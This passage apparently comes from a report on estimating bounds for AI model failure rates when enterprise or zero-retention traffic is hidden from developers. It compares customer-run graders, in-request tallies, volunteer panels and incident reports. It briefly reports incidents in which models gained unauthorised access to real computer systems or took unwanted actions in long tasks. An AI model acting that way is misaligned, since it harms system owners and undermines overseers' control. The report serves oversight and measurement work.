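| Unlimited | – | 0.020% | 14.3 | 30.01% |

The first million visible responses make the claim much more robust. Adding more responses, however many, would raise the largest allowable Γ from 12.5 to at most 14.3.

Each kind of failure needs its own Γ. An accounting firm's traffic may produce almost no sexual content but many invented figures. If the developer uses one Γ for all kinds of failure, it has to be large enough for the kind that needs the largest value.

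### How large is the hidden share?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of its traffic is never seen. Williams and colleagues list the kinds of traffic they excluded but not the amount. PitchBook (2026), an investment data company, put enterprise customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026, but revenue is a poor guide to the share of traffic that is never seen.

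The table shows how much u matters when the visible rate is 0.02%.

| Hidden share | Bound at Γ = 3 | Bound at Γ = 10 | Bound at Γ = 30 | Largest Γ that keeps r below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% | 0.038% | 0.078% | 41 |
| 30% | 0.032% | 0.074% | 0.194% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.040% | 0.110% | 0.310% | 9 |
| 80% | 0.052% | 0.164% | 0.484% | 6 |

Developers could probably calculate u, the hidden share of responses, from their billing records, as long as they count responses and not conversations. If 10% of conversations are hidden and each contains ten times as many responses as a visible one, 53% of responses are hidden.

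### What could justify a value of Γ

The best evidence we have comes from the comparisons of consumer chats. Switching from one ChatGPT model's conversations to the next model's changed failure rates by up to about 2.5×, and 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rates. A Γ of 10 is therefore a reasonable guess for ordinary chat failures. But all of those users had agreed to share their chats, and none of the comparisons included business traffic.

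The mix of subjects alone can make Γ large. In the first section's invented example, the overall failure rate was 0.0216%, and mental-health crisis conversations failed 0.40% of the time. If the hidden traffic came entirely from crisis services, Γ would be about 19, and with u = 30% the overall rate would be 0.135%. If the hidden traffic were all coding, Γ would be about 0.5. A more plausible mix of 60% coding, 30% general advice and 10% crisis conversations gives a Γ of 2.4.

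Regulated businesses could differ in either direction. A hospital's patients may raise exactly the subjects on which models fail most. But a hospital may also restrict the model to a few tasks, test its instructions and have staff check the results. Confidential work is similarly varied, since it includes both routine contract summaries and requests from people who don't want a safety team to see what they are doing. (OpenAI's approval process for ZDR may keep some of the latter out.)

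Agentic work is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Limited internal use revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. Williams and colleagues say that agentic tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, and that public data would need separate validation before anyone used it to predict agentic failures.

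The number of steps alone can make a task much riskier than a chat. If each step independently has a 0.02% chance of failure, a task with 300 steps has about a 6% chance of at least one failure, roughly 290 times the chance for a single response. A claim about Γ therefore has to specify the unit, because Γ is still 1 if the developer counts responses but about 290 if they compare whole tasks with single-response chats.

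Customers whose traffic is never seen may also use a different model. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremism failures in ChatGPT rose about 18-fold, though from only about 0.1 per 100,000 responses. If many businesses stay on an older model, comparing them with consumers on the latest one can't separate the effect of the traffic from the effect of the model.

A developer could test its choice of Γ by treating part of its visible traffic as hidden. It would leave out one country, subject or type of customer at a time and compare that group's failure rate with everyone else's. If the largest ratio among 50 groups were 4, a Γ of 10 would have some support. Business customers without ZDR would be the most relevant groups, if their contracts allowed the comparison.

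Anthropic had the data for a direct comparison from 9 June to 1 September 2026, when it retained text from Claude Fable 5 customers who would otherwise have had zero data retention (ZDR). With those customers' permission, it could have run a grader on the text and kept only the counts. The comparison would still have excluded customers who couldn't accept retention. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

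### Measuring hidden traffic without collecting it

A developer can reduce u itself if someone counts the failures where the data already are. The table compares four ways to do this. The bounds assume that a grader with sensitivity s detects no failures in n randomly chosen responses.

| Method | Who selects the sample | Who can check the grader | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers run the developer's grader and return counts | The customers | The customers, using their own records | 3/(sn) for the customers who report |
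| A grader runs during each request and keeps only tallies | The developer's software | Nobody, once the text is gone | 3/(sn) for all the traffic it covers |
| A panel of customers shares its text | Customers who agree to join | The developer | 3/(sn) for the panel, or for everyone who would join if invited at random |
| People report incidents | Whoever notices a failure | Investigators check each report | None |

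Some businesses already evaluate their own AI systems. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before deployment, then evaluates them in live use. A batch of 100 simulations takes less than ten minutes and has caught problems such as failed tool calls. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, which suggests that many smaller businesses would need a ready-made tool.

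Nubank's tests are meant to improve its own product, and 100 simulations without a failure would give an upper bound of 3%, which is too high for rare failures. To get a lower bound, many customers would have to run the same version of the same grader on random samples of their stored traffic. Systems such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already put the necessary records in customers' own storage. Customers would also have to decide whether to report before they knew their results. Suppose ten customers each grade 10,000 responses, and nine find no failures while the tenth finds 50. If the tenth doesn't report, the developer sees no failures in 90,000 responses and calculates an upper bound of 0.0033%. The rate across all ten samples is 0.05%, fifteen times that bound.

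Only the customer can check whether the grader was right. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence but doesn't remove it. A hospital, for example, could have its clinicians label a few hundred of its conversations and return the grader's error counts along with the failure counts.

**Tallies without storage.** Even under ZDR, OpenAI's automated checks already examine the text while the model is answering. A grader for ordinary failures could run at the same time on a random 1% of requests, count the failures and discard the text. Because software would pick the requests, customers with poor results couldn't drop out afterwards. Of the four methods, this could come closest to a random sample of the hidden traffic, though customers covered by the GDPR would have to instruct the developer to run the grader.

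The weakness is that nobody can review the grader's decisions. False alarms are tolerable for an upper bound, because the developer can count every flag as a real failure. For example, 150 flags in a million responses give an upper bound of 0.0172% on the flag rate. If the grader catches at least 80% of failures, the true failure rate is at most 0.0172% / 0.8, or about 0.0215%. Missed failures are more dangerous. If the developer overestimates the share of failures the grader catches, as it might after testing the grader on artificial failures, the bound is too low.

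Outsiders could check some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Such assessors could examine the grader's code and its results on visible chats, but not its decisions on text that no longer exists.

A grader that discards each request would miss misuse that spans multiple sessions, the kind that led Anthropic to require retention. It should still be enough to detect an insult or an invented fact in a single response.

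A developer can study a panel of customers who volunteer their traffic. OpenAI already lets business customers share their API inputs and outputs, for the whole organisation or for single projects. It says it uses the data to "measure model quality" and to inform future evaluation and training. The developer can check the grader's work on this text. But a company can share its harmless projects and keep the sensitive ones private, so the panel may look safer than the rest of the company's traffic.

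Random invitations would make a panel much more informative. Suppose the developer invites hidden customers at random, in proportion to their traffic, and customers with 40% of the invited traffic agree to share all of theirs. The panel then represents the 40% of hidden traffic whose owners would agree if asked, including those never invited. With u = 30%, the share of traffic the developer knows nothing about falls to 18%. If the developer accepts volunteers instead, the panel represents only its members' traffic. Payment might persuade more customers to join, but it wouldn't release a law firm from its duty of confidentiality.

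Incident reports, like monitoring alerts, can set a minimum failure rate but not a maximum. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Dividing three by all of Claude's traffic would give a minimum rate for this kind of failure.

Reports can still show that a chosen Γ is too low. If hidden customers sent ten million requests and reported 3,000 confirmed failures, their failure rate would be at least 0.03%. With a visible rate of 0.02%, Γ would have to be at least 1.5. A lack of reports wouldn't support a low Γ, because users may not recognise an invented fact or may have no reason to report it.

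### When half the hidden traffic reports no failures

Suppose 30% of traffic is hidden, and customers who account for half of that agree to run the developer's grader. They check one random response in each of a million conversations and report no failures. If the grader catches every failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in their traffic is 0.0003%.

The other half of the hidden traffic, 15% of all traffic, is still unseen. Putting the three parts together gives

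r ≤ 0.7 × 0.02% + 0.15 × 0.0003% + 0.15 × r_unseen

= 0.01405% + 0.15 × r_unseen.

With no assumption about the traffic that is still unseen, the upper bound is about 15%. If that traffic fails at most ten times as often as the visible traffic, the bound is 0.044%, down from 0.074% before the customers reported. The claim that r is below 0.1% now holds up to Γ ≈ 29 instead of 14.

Checking a billion conversations from the same customers would barely change these figures, because those customers already contribute at most 0.000045 percentage points to the bound. Recruiting more customers would help far more. To prove that r is below 0.1% without assuming anything about the unseen traffic, the developer would have to reduce that traffic to less than 0.086% of the total, which means measuring about 99.7% of what was originally hidden.

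The visible rate is the safer reference here because it gives a higher bound than the reporting customers' rate. The developer might prefer to compare the unseen customers with the ones that reported, since both groups are businesses with similar contracts. If the unseen group's failure rate is at most ten times the reporting group's upper bound, r is below 0.0145%. But customers that refuse to run a grader may have stricter confidentiality rules, more sensitive work or results they would rather not disclose.

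The report of no failures also needs checking. At the visible rate of 0.02%, a million responses would contain about 200 failures. Finding none means either that these customers' failure rate is at least 67 times lower than the visible rate, or that the grader missed most of the failures. For example, a grader that can't read the customers' file format would also find none. Before using the 0.0003% figure, the developer should ask each customer to run the grader on a few hundred planted failures in the same format and report how many it caught.
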